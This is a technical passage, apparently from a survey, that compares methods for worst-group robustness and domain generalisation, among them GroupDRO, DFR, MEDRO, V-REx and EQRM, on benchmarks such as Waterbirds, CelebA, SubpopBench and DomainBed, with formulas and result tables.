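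**PG-DRO** keeps the uncertainty about which group an example belongs to. Ghosal and Li first train a classifier on a small labelled sample to recognise the spurious feature, for instance the background. For each training image, it gives a probability for each background. A waterbird with a probability of 0.7 for water and 0.3 for land then counts as 0.7 of an example in one group and 0.3 in the other. If $Q_{ie}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $e$, $\ell_i$ is its loss and $\tilde n_e=\sum_iQ_{ie}$ is the group's effective size, the objective is

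$$\min_\theta\max_e\Big\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_e}\sum_iQ_{ie}\,\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_e}}\Big\}.$$

When every probability is 0 or 1, this is GroupDRO with the size adjustment. Suppose three waterbirds have losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and their probabilities of having a land background are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Before the adjustment, the risk is $(0.02+0.3+0.9)/1.5\approx0.81$ for waterbirds on land and 0.39 for waterbirds on water. With labels of only 0 or 1, the second bird would count toward just one group.

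On CelebA, PG-DRO reached 90.0% and GroupDRO with all the group labels reached 88.7%. Both this lead and the 0.3-point lead on Waterbirds are within the variation between runs. PG-DRO's main benefit is that it needs fewer group labels, since it used only those from the validation set.

### Labels for validation

Most methods that don't need group labels on the training data still use group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop. For JTT, these settings include how long to train the first model and how much weight to put on its errors. When Ghosal and Li used only 5% of the labelled validation images, about 60 for Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.0%, while PG-DRO's fell from 91.0% to 89.2%.

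On CelebA, 5% of the validation set is still 988 images. With only those labelled, JTT's accuracy was 82.2%, slightly higher than with all the labels. The number of labelled images seems to matter rather than the percentage, so labelling several hundred validation images may be a sensible compromise.

Garg and colleagues remove the need for validation labels as well. Their method, neural classification trees, repeats three steps:

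1. Train a network to assign each image to its current class or branch.
2. Send the images it gets right to an "easy" branch and those it gets wrong to a "hard" branch.
3. Treat each branch as a separate label and train again.

At test time, the branch with the highest score determines the predicted class. The method chooses its settings and number of rounds by validation accuracy on the worst branch it has found, rather than on the worst true group.

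Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, close to the results of methods that use labelled validation data. The branches matched the true groups fairly well. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land.

Much like JTT, the method assumes that a network learns the spurious feature first. It was no better than ERM on a digit task where one digit was rare, with a worst-group accuracy of 93.7% against ERM's 93.9%. Garg and colleagues also warn that it will fail to separate minority examples that are easy to learn.

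*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) looks for minority images by measuring how a fully trained network responds to perturbed inputs. Retraining with more weight on the flagged images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, although the method flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contain. Missing a minority image is the more serious mistake, because extra weight on a majority image that the model already classifies correctly does little harm. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one dataset and one training run.

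### Wrong class labels

Methods that use errors or high losses to identify a neglected group can also pick out mislabelled examples. Suppose 5% of the Waterbirds labels are wrong at random and JTT's first model always follows the background. Its errors are then mislabelled majority images and correctly labelled minority images, each 4.75% of the data, so half of the extra weight goes to examples with wrong labels.

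Label noise within the minority groups causes a different problem. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test that corrupts up to 60% of the class labels in minority groups and leaves all other labels unchanged. In Waterbirds, a mislabeled waterbird on land is recorded as a landbird on land, which is a majority group. At 60% noise, grouping by the recorded labels leaves about 96 of the 240 minority images in the minority groups and moves the other 144 to the majority groups, where they strengthen the correlation between background and label. JTT would also miss these images, because a model that relies on the background would predict their wrong labels.

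### Shifts inside a group

Even with perfect labels, GroupDRO assumes that each group has the same distribution at test time as in training. V-REx's affine combinations also keep each group's distribution fixed. This is a strong assumption for a group with only a few dozen examples.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, relax it by letting each group's distribution $P_e$ change to a nearby distribution $Q_e$ before mixing the groups:

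$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_eq_eQ_e:\ q_e\ge0,\ \sum_eq_e=1,\ W_\infty(Q_e,P_e)\le\epsilon_e\Big\}.$$

The condition on the Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$ means that one can turn $P_e$ into $Q_e$ without moving any example by more than $\epsilon_e$. Jo and colleagues measure how far an example moves using its features in the network's last hidden layer, and they keep its label fixed. Unlike an f-divergence ball, this set allows new examples as well as new weights on existing ones.

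The limit is $\epsilon_e=\epsilon/\sqrt{n_e}$, so small groups can shift further. In Waterbirds, the limit for the smallest group is about eight times that for the largest. Training adds one step to GroupDRO's algorithm. After drawing an example, the algorithm moves the example's features one step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back if they have moved further than $\epsilon_e$. It then uses the moved features to update the group's weight and the model's parameters.

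The result is somewhat more conservative than the formula requires because some of the moved features may not correspond to any real image. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* uses a similar method, but moves the inputs instead of the features, and tests it on financial data.

To create shifts inside a group, Jo and colleagues changed only the minority group in three datasets. In Colored MNIST, they rotated its test images by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, its training images showed only waterfowl and its test images showed only seabirds. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses at test time. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs for the shifted datasets:

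| Dataset | GroupDRO, original | Hierarchical, original | GroupDRO, shifted | Hierarchical, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |

On the original datasets, the methods differ by about a point or less. The hierarchical method's clearest gain is 12.3 points on the shifted version of CelebA, though it still scored 18.3 points lower there than on the original dataset. On Colored MNIST, GroupDRO's results varied by 8.2 points between runs, which makes the 5.9-point gain uncertain.

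Both methods did better on the shifted Waterbirds than on the original, even though the shifted version is a harder test. Jo and colleagues trace this to three landbird species that the original dataset labels as waterbirds. After they corrected these labels, worst-group accuracy without the shift rose to 94.1% for GroupDRO and 95.1% for the hierarchical method, above the shifted results. The correction raised GroupDRO's score by 3.5 points, which is more than the hierarchical method's lead over GroupDRO on either version of Waterbirds.

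## Results when the mix of known groups changes

GroupDRO was designed for the case where the group labels are correct and only the groups' proportions change. But someone with those labels can also use them in simpler ways, such as balancing the training data before ordinary training. GroupDRO's extra complexity is worthwhile only if it performs better than these simpler methods.

### Balancing the data

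Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared GroupDRO with two ways of balancing groups. *Subsampling* discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. *Reweighting* keeps all the data but samples it so that each group is equally common in the training batches on average. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments. Each method got 50 random combinations of settings per dataset, with five runs of each, and they selected models by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent:

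| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| GroupDRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

The three methods that use group labels differed significantly only on MultiNLI. GroupDRO had the highest average over the four datasets, 80.5% compared with 78.8% for subsampling, but subsampling would be about a point ahead if MultiNLI were excluded. Subsampling also uses little data, keeping only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds (56 per group). With subsampling, a pass through the training data took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for GroupDRO.

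Subsampling also depends less on regularisation than GroupDRO and reweighting do. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues considered only models trained with a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for GroupDRO and 12.0 for reweighting. This fits the earlier explanation of why weights lose their effect. Removing an example near the boundary of a maximum-margin classifier can move the boundary permanently, while changing the example's weight has no lasting effect.

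The ERM scores are far above the 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019. The later search also covered the learning rate and batch size, so some of GroupDRO's original lead probably came from weak settings for ERM. However, the search did not include the group-size adjustment, which had raised GroupDRO's accuracy on Waterbirds by almost six points.

GroupDRO's lead on MultiNLI may be due to how rarely the shortcut applies there. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the sentence pairs, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling removes the correlation completely but keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing so much data cancels the benefit, whereas GroupDRO can correct a mild shortcut without such a drastic change.

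### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports that a ResNet-50 trained with ERM on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual test images, but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. A network trained without any minority images scored 38.4% on the usual images and 94% on the grey ones. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background.

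The paper's method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), therefore changes only that layer:

1. Train a network with ERM, without using group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the remaining network's features for a held-out set with equal numbers from each group.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to those features.

In practice, step 3 fits ten classifiers on different balanced subsets of the validation data and averages them. The only setting to tune is the strength of a penalty on the classifier's weights.

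DFR's worst-group accuracy, with the GroupDRO score listed for comparison in parentheses, was 92.9% (91.4%) on Waterbirds, 88.3% (88.9%) on CelebA, 74.7% (77.7%) on MultiNLI and 70.1% (69.9%) on CivilComments. Without any group labels on the training set, DFR did slightly better than GroupDRO on Waterbirds and CivilComments, came close on CelebA and again fell behind on MultiNLI.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because DFR trains on the validation data, while GroupDRO uses them only to choose settings. Half of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds validation set are on land, so DFR trains on more examples of that group than the 56 in the training set. The extra examples matter, since retraining the last layer on the original training data worked considerably less well.

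The ranking can reverse in GroupDRO's favor when there are few minority images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that GroupDRO generally corrected models better than DFR when both had the same number of minority images, although GroupDRO took longer to converge. Most of the study's datasets had only ten images in each rare group. The study attributes GroupDRO's advantage to updating the whole network and using all the majority data.

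DFR's results also depend on how the groups are balanced. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared discarding examples, repeating them and changing their weights, using a small image transformer. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the choice greatly affected worst-group accuracy but barely changed average accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

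### Does GroupDRO learn better features?

If ERM already learns good features, GroupDRO might succeed because it learns a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by training networks with different methods and then applying DFR to all of them. DFR fits a new last layer to every network in the same way, so any remaining difference must come from the features.

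On Waterbirds, retraining raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while GroupDRO's fell from 90.6% to 90%. The study covered six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. GroupDRO could be applied to all of them except the X-rays, which had no group labels for training. After retraining, no robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset, even though GroupDRO's size adjustment, penalty strength and learning rate were tuned by grid search and ERM used standard settings.

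Retraining the last layer did not improve the best GroupDRO models either, except on the satellite images, where the validation data came from the same later years as the test data. The last layers GroupDRO had trained were apparently already nearly optimal. Retraining did improve many GroupDRO networks that had trained for too long, so these networks still contained the useful features, but their last layers had come to give those features too little weight.

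The same test helps explain why GroupDRO needs regularisation. Of the L2 penalty strengths tested with ERM on CelebA, no penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was retrained, but the highest afterwards. A strong penalty seems mainly to prevent a bad last layer, which matters much less if that layer will be replaced.

However, Waterbirds is weak evidence about feature learning. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, because its general pretraining had already taught it to recognise birds. Training on Waterbirds raised this to only 92.9%. The results on the other datasets, where training improved the features more, support the conclusion better.

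Running GroupDRO on the last layer alone may not give the usual scores. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) did this with frozen ResNet-50 features and got 65.4% and 75.7% on two datasets where published GroupDRO scores were 91.4% and 88.9%. The paper cautions that these results are not directly comparable, because its features came from a deliberately simple training setup and it used a different evaluation set. Still, a good last layer needs both good features and data that show which features are reliable.

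### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

All of these studies rely heavily on the same few datasets. Yang and colleagues built a broader benchmark, SubpopBench, with images, text, clinical notes and X-rays. They distinguish four types of shift, most of which can occur together in one dataset:

| Type of shift | What happens in the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label, but not at test time | Backgrounds in Waterbirds |
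| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are much rarer than others | Negation words in MultiNLI |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | Deaths in hospital notes |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attribute values in the test data are missing | New backgrounds for familiar objects |

The classification comes from splitting an input $x$ into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label, and attributes $a$:

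$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

If the bird in a Waterbirds image is too blurred to identify, the first factor is 1. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all birds are on water, so a water background makes the second factor about 3.7 for the label "waterbird". Multiplying this by the 23% of birds that are waterbirds gives an 85% probability that the bird is a waterbird. In the test set, the background carries no information about the label, so the second factor is 1 and the probability equals the share of waterbirds.

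Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, then reran the best with three random seeds. They trained over 10,000 models in all. The table shows average worst-group accuracy for some of the methods, first with group labels available for training and validation, then with none:

| Method | With group labels | Without group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 70.8 | 63.6 |
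| Classifier retraining (CRT) | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| Resampling | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GroupDRO | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| LISA | 69.5 | 60.0 |
| DFR | 67.8 | 66.2 |
| ERM | 62.0 | 59.9 |

CRT, which is closely related to DFR, retrains the last layer on balanced samples, and LISA trains on blended pairs of examples. With group labels, GroupDRO came fourth, 1.2 points behind plain reweighting.

When group labels were available, Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test set, so these averages show the best each method could do with ideal tuning. For three datasets, the overview's figures differ from the worst-group accuracies in the detailed results. Averaged over the other nine, GroupDRO is still fourth, with 73.9% compared with 74.9% for reweighting.

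GroupDRO scored 78.6% on Waterbirds, well below the results of the earlier studies. The hyperparameter search covered the learning rate, the batch size and the speed at which GroupDRO's weights change, but not the strength of the L2 penalty, which had been crucial in 2019. This omission may well have put GroupDRO at a disadvantage.

GroupDRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR (a set of chest X-rays), the only two datasets for which Yang and colleagues list attribute imbalance as the sole type of shift. On MultiNLI, it beat reweighting by 7.2 points. Two datasets are too few to establish a rule, but these results agree with those of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues and make GroupDRO a sensible first choice for problems like MultiNLI.

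Without group labels, every method that needs groups used the classes instead. GroupDRO came fourth again, behind DFR and two versions of CRT. On Waterbirds, DFR had an accuracy of 89.0% and GroupDRO 73.1%. DFR's result probably overstates what it can do without group labels, because the Waterbirds validation set has an even mix of backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

Yang and colleagues also tested where in the network balancing helps. Balancing the data used to train the last layer improved on ERM by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance. It didn't help under attribute imbalance, but balancing the data used to learn the features helped there by 1.1 points. Neither kind of balancing helped when the test data contained new attribute values. Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM's features are good enough only for certain shifts. The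 1.1-point gain is small, but it is a reason not to extend the findings on Waterbirds and CelebA to every dataset.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Group labels may matter more for choosing a model than for training one. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for GroupDRO and by 10.4 to 24.4 points for the other methods.

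Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst *class* is a much better criterion for people who have no group labels. Averaged over all 12 datasets, stopping training when this was highest gave a worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below the best attainable in the same run. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left it 10.2 points below on average, and 30.9 points below on CheXpert, another set of chest X-rays.

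Worst-class accuracy can still miss a failing group, just as dividing Waterbirds by label hid the background classifier's failures. But in the balanced validation set, that classifier gets only half of each class right, so selection by worst-class accuracy would reject it. The small loss on Waterbirds (0.8 points) is therefore partly due to that balance. On CelebA, the loss was 5.0 points.

### The cost in other metrics

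In SubpopBench, gains in worst-group accuracy could come with large losses in precision. On CelebA, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 62.6% to 89.0%, but the share of its "blond" predictions that were correct fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.2% to 74.5%, while precision for the rarer class fell from 37.6% to 28.3%. To catch more cases in a neglected group, a model often has to predict the rare label more readily, which also produces more false alarms.

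Confidence became less reliable too. The *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy, rose from 3.3% to 8.0% on CelebA and from 8.6% to 21.1% on CheXpert. False alarms and misplaced confidence both matter in a clinic, so the model with the highest worst-group accuracy is not necessarily the best choice.

### What about V-REx?

SubpopBench does not include V-REx. It does include IRM, which had an average worst-group accuracy of 60.8% with group labels, slightly below ERM's 62.0%. This result is only weak evidence about V-REx, because IRM and V-REx use different penalties.

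The most direct evidence for V-REx on this kind of shift is Qiao and Low's noisy-label experiment on Waterbirds, where V-REx was about two points better or worse than ERM, depending on how they defined the environments. This result gives little reason to prefer V-REx when all the groups are known and only their proportions will change. In that case, the test distribution is a mixture of the training groups, so extrapolating beyond such mixtures is unnecessary.

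### A classifier for each group

GroupDRO makes one classifier serve every group. In 2025, Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed MEDRO, which shares the features but gives each group its own last layer, or *head*. If $R_{i,j}$ is the risk of group $i$'s head on data from group $j$, MEDRO minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^m R_{i,i}(\theta)+\gamma\max_{i,j}R_{i,j}(\theta).$$

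The first term trains each head on its own group. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises the worst combination of head and group. Four groups give 16 combinations. The second term is essential on a dataset like Waterbirds, where each group contains only one label. Without it, the head for waterbirds on land could predict "waterbird" every time.

At test time nobody knows which group an image belongs to, so MEDRO either averages the outputs of all the heads or uses a small *gating* network to compute each head's weight from the features.

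In a controlled comparison, all methods used ResNet-50 with a strong L2 penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent over five runs:

| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.9 | 39.2 ± 2.1 | 95.5 | 23.5 ± 3.8 |
| GroupDRO | 93.7 | 85.7 ± 2.2 | 96.1 | 84.1 ± 2.4 |
| MEDRO | 92.2 | 89.4 ± 1.2 | 94.2 | 86.3 ± 1.9 |

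MEDRO's 3.7-point gain on CelebA is fairly convincing. Its 2.2-point gain on Waterbirds is about as large as the variation between runs, and the 2019 adjustment for group size gained more without any extra heads.

Jeong and colleagues also ran MEDRO on eight SubpopBench datasets. Its average worst-group accuracy was 69.5%, or 70.0% with gating, compared with 69.3% for LISA, 68.7% for reweighting and 67.4% for GroupDRO. To check whether the extra heads alone explained the gain, they trained GroupDRO with several heads and averaged them. This version reached 67.8%, so most of the improvement over GroupDRO seems to come from the new objective.

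MEDRO's lead over LISA is less certain. One of the eight datasets, Living17, tests models on new subclasses of animals, and the figures listed for the older methods on that dataset are average accuracies. Without Living17, LISA averages 74.9%, MEDRO 74.8% and MEDRO with gating 75.2%. MEDRO clearly improves on GroupDRO as SubpopBench tuned it, but performs only about as well as the best of the older methods.

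### Larger pretrained models

Changing the pretrained network has often raised scores more than changing the training method. Izmailov and colleagues took ConvNeXt, a newer image network pretrained on more photographs, trained it with plain ERM, and then retrained its last layer with DFR. Worst-group accuracy reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, the best published results at the time. Both scores beat DFR with ResNet-50 and GroupDRO's 2019 results. Across 78 models on each dataset, those with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining.

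Waterbirds has lost much of its value as a test. Another version of ConvNeXt reached 94% without training its features on the dataset, and 94.3% with that training. The model's pretraining data included many of the same bird species as labelled classes, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning.

Larger pretraining collections help less when the new task looks nothing like them. In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues compared versions of the same image transformer with different pretraining:

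| Pretraining images | Waterbirds, ERM | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (1.2 million) | 51.2 | 40.4 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-21K (14 million) | 69.9 | 47.5 | 69.1 |
| SWAG (3.6 billion) | 82.7 | 48.7 | 72.5 |

Pretraining on billions of images instead of about a million raised worst-group accuracy by 31.5 points on bird photographs but by only 8.3 on X-rays. On the X-rays, retraining the last layer with group labels helped far more than the extra images did, even when the model was pretrained on the smallest collection.

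The choice of groups still matters when GroupDRO is used with large pretrained models. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) adapted vision models using information already recorded with the images. In one comparison, robust training scored 52.5% when the groups were cell lines and 42.3% when they were laboratory plates. The paper concludes that groups must be relevant to the task and that dividing the data very finely prevents effective training.

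Results for large language models also suggest that GroupDRO's weighting scheme can be improved. When Fodeh and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on clinical messages, standard GroupDRO gave a lower validation loss than ordinary fine-tuning, and their own variant lowered the average group loss by a further 34.4%. But a lower loss does not always mean better labels, as their results with a 3-billion-parameter model showed.

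## Results on environments absent from training

The test distributions in the previous section were mostly mixtures of the training groups, which is the case GroupDRO guards against. A new environment may not resemble any mixture of the old ones. V-REx and dozens of other methods are meant for this problem, known as *domain generalisation*. For years, researchers tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so the published scores were hard to compare.

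### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed. Its first release covered nine methods and seven image datasets, each with three to six environments. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. In Terra Incognita, they are four places where automatic cameras photograph wildlife. Every method goes through the same steps:

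1. Hold out one environment for testing.
2. Train 20 networks on the other environments, each with a random combination of settings.
3. Select one of the 20 networks and measure its accuracy on the held-out environment.
4. Repeat with each environment held out in turn, and average the results.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, so their error bars include chance variation in the hyperparameter search. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

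The third step is the difficult one. Normally one would select the network that does best on validation data resembling the test data, but for a new environment no such data exist. The study compares three rules:

- *Training-environment validation* sets aside 20% of the data from each training environment and selects the network with the highest accuracy on all of it together. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
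- *Leave-one-environment-out validation* also holds out each training environment in turn and trains on the rest. It selects the settings with the highest average accuracy on the held-out environments, then retrains on all the training environments. This assumes that the training and test environments come from the same wider population.
- *Test-environment validation* selects the network that does best on data from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, but it gives an idea of what a method could do with better settings. To limit the advantage, they allow only one check per network, at the end of training.

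Researchers can also choose settings on a different dataset, as in the robot-control tests of V-REx, but this works only if the two datasets are closely related. Because every selection rule relies on an assumption about the test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain-generalisation method without a selection rule is incomplete.

### How selection can decide the ranking

Colored MNIST shows how much depends on the rule. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

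| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Test-environment validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| GroupDRO | 52.0 | 32.2 | 61.2 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

V-REx, in a later run that used only the first rule, scored 52.1%.

The differences in colour between environments explain why every method scores about 52% under the first rule. The three environments have the wrong colour in 10%, 20% and 90% of images, and each takes a turn as the test environment. When the 90% environment is held out, a network that follows colour is right only 10% of the time. When either of the others is held out, the training data include the 90% environment, so colour is wrong in 50% or 55% of the training images. That makes colour nearly useless, so even ERM relies on shape, which is right 75% of the time. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%.

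The methods can therefore differ mainly when the 90% environment is held out, and there the first rule hides the difference. Suppose a search over V-REx's settings produces one network that uses shape and another, trained with a weak penalty, that uses colour. The shape network has a validation accuracy of 75% and the colour network 85%, so the rule selects the colour network. It would do so even if 19 of the 20 networks in the search ignored colour.

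Leaving out one training environment at a time fails for a different reason. With only two training environments, each trial network trains on one. V-REx's penalty is then zero, because a single risk has no variance, so the trial can't help choose $\beta$. GroupDRO with a single group is the same as ERM. If one of the two is the 90% environment, a network trained on either will learn a colour rule that is usually wrong in the other. This selection method then favours settings under which the network learns very little, which probably explains why ERM's accuracy fell to 34.2%.

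With validation data from the test environment, IRM gained 18.4 points and ERM 6.5, so the two methods are either level or almost 12 points apart, depending on the selection rule. V-REx also benefits from such data. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) held out only the 90% environment and chose settings using test data. After an initial period of ERM training, V-REx reached 71.6%, compared with 29.0% for GroupDRO and 27.9% for ERM. They acknowledge that they also used test performance to decide which settings to search.

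This kind of tuning is rarely possible, and where it is, there may be a simpler solution. Someone who knows the colours will reverse can convert the images to greyscale. Plain ERM trained on greyscale images reached 72.1% in the same experiment.

### Results on real images

The choice of selection rule mattered less on the other six datasets. Switching from the first rule to the second lowered ERM's average from 67.0% to 63.8% over all seven datasets, but only from 69.5% to 68.7% without Colored MNIST. No method beat ERM's seven-dataset average by more than a percentage point under any of the three rules. ERM also beat previously published results for specialised methods, for instance 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning.

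The first release did not include V-REx. Eastwood and colleagues list later DomainBed results for five datasets of real images, using training-environment validation:

| Dataset | ERM | V-REx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 66.4 | 66.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 46.4 | 43.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.6 | 33.3 |
| Average of all five | 63.3 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
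| Average without DomainNet | 68.9 | 69.0 | 67.6 |

(Their own average for GroupDRO is 60.9, slightly above the average of the five scores they list.)

V-REx's whole deficit comes from DomainNet, a dataset of images in six styles, including clip art, infographics and quick drawings. GroupDRO does about as badly there but is also behind on the other four datasets, mainly on Terra Incognita.

Unequal difficulty may be part of the problem with DomainNet. ERM's accuracy ranges from 12.2% when the test environment is quick drawings to 59.6% when it is photographs. If some styles are also harder to learn in training, V-REx will penalise a good model for its unequal risks, and GroupDRO will concentrate on the hardest style. This can't be the full explanation, because IRM tolerates unequal noise in theory and still scored only 33.9%. The results for V-REx and IRM had standard errors of almost three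 points, compared with 0.1 for ERM, so the penalties may have made training unstable.

Even when models were selected using data from the test environment, V-REx scored 30.1% on DomainNet and GroupDRO 33.4%, compared with 41.3% for ERM. Poor selection therefore doesn't explain the gap on that dataset. On the other four datasets, selecting models this way almost eliminates the differences, with averages of 70.9% for ERM, 70.8% for GroupDRO and 70.6% for V-REx. GroupDRO's smaller deficit outside DomainNet may therefore be due to selection, but neither method beat ERM on average, even with access to test data.

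### Between the average and the worst case

Eastwood and colleagues object to judging robust methods by average accuracy because it can hide failures in a few environments. But they consider worst-case training too conservative, since it guards against outcomes that are unlikely in practice.

Their compromise is *quantile risk minimisation*. It assumes that the training and test environments are random draws from the same population, so a model's risk in a new environment is a random number. The objective is the level that this risk stays within with probability $\alpha$:

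$$\min_\theta\;\inf\big\{t:\Pr_e\big(R_e(\theta)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

Setting $\alpha=0.5$ gives the median risk, and $\alpha=1$ gives the worst case. To see how the choice matters, suppose there are ten equally likely environments and three candidate models:

| Model | Risks | Average | 0.9-quantile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 in seven, 1.3 in three | 0.46 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
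| B | 0.2 in eight, 0.4 in one, 3.0 in one | 0.50 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.6 in all ten | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Model A is best on average, model C is best in the worst case, and model B is best at the 0.9-quantile. Model B would suit someone who can accept failure in one environment out of ten, but not someone for whom that failure would be a disaster.

With only a few training environments, one has to guess the shape of the risk distribution. The simplest version of their algorithm, EQRM, assumes a normal distribution and minimises

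$$\bar R+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the sample standard deviation of the training risks and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. For training risks of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, this gives 0.74 at $\alpha=0.75$, 0.96 at $\alpha=0.9$ and 1.34 at $\alpha=0.99$. The last two values are above the highest training risk, so EQRM extrapolates much as V-REx does. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit and the method requires equal risks.

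EQRM's $\alpha$ is a probability, so in principle it is easier to choose than V-REx's $\beta$. With error rates as the risks, EQRM selects shape over colour in the original Colored MNIST once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.92. For real networks, however, Eastwood and colleagues searched values from $1-e^{-100}$ to $1-e^{-1000}$, which are too close to 1 to be meaningful as probabilities of success. They note that interpreting $\alpha$ precisely requires many independently sampled environments, and Colored MNIST has only two for training.

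Like V-REx, EQRM has difficulty when label noise differs between environments, but Eastwood and colleagues argue that this isn't always a fault. In the earlier three-variable system, varying label noise led V-REx to predict from an effect of the label instead of its cause. If the variance of the label noise later rises from 4 to 9, the causal model's risk rises to 9, while the risk of predicting from the effect stays at 1. Equal risks can therefore be the better goal for someone who wants stable performance rather than the true causes, as long as the effect doesn't become noisier.

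On DomainBed's five real datasets, EQRM averaged 64.1%, slightly above ERM. It scored 41.0% on DomainNet, where V-REx had performed very poorly. EQRM starts with ERM training and then continues at a very low learning rate. Eastwood and colleagues observe that lowering the learning rate after the ERM stage seems to stabilise domain-generalisation methods generally. They took V-REx's scores from DomainBed instead of retraining it this way, so its training procedure might partly explain its failure on DomainNet.

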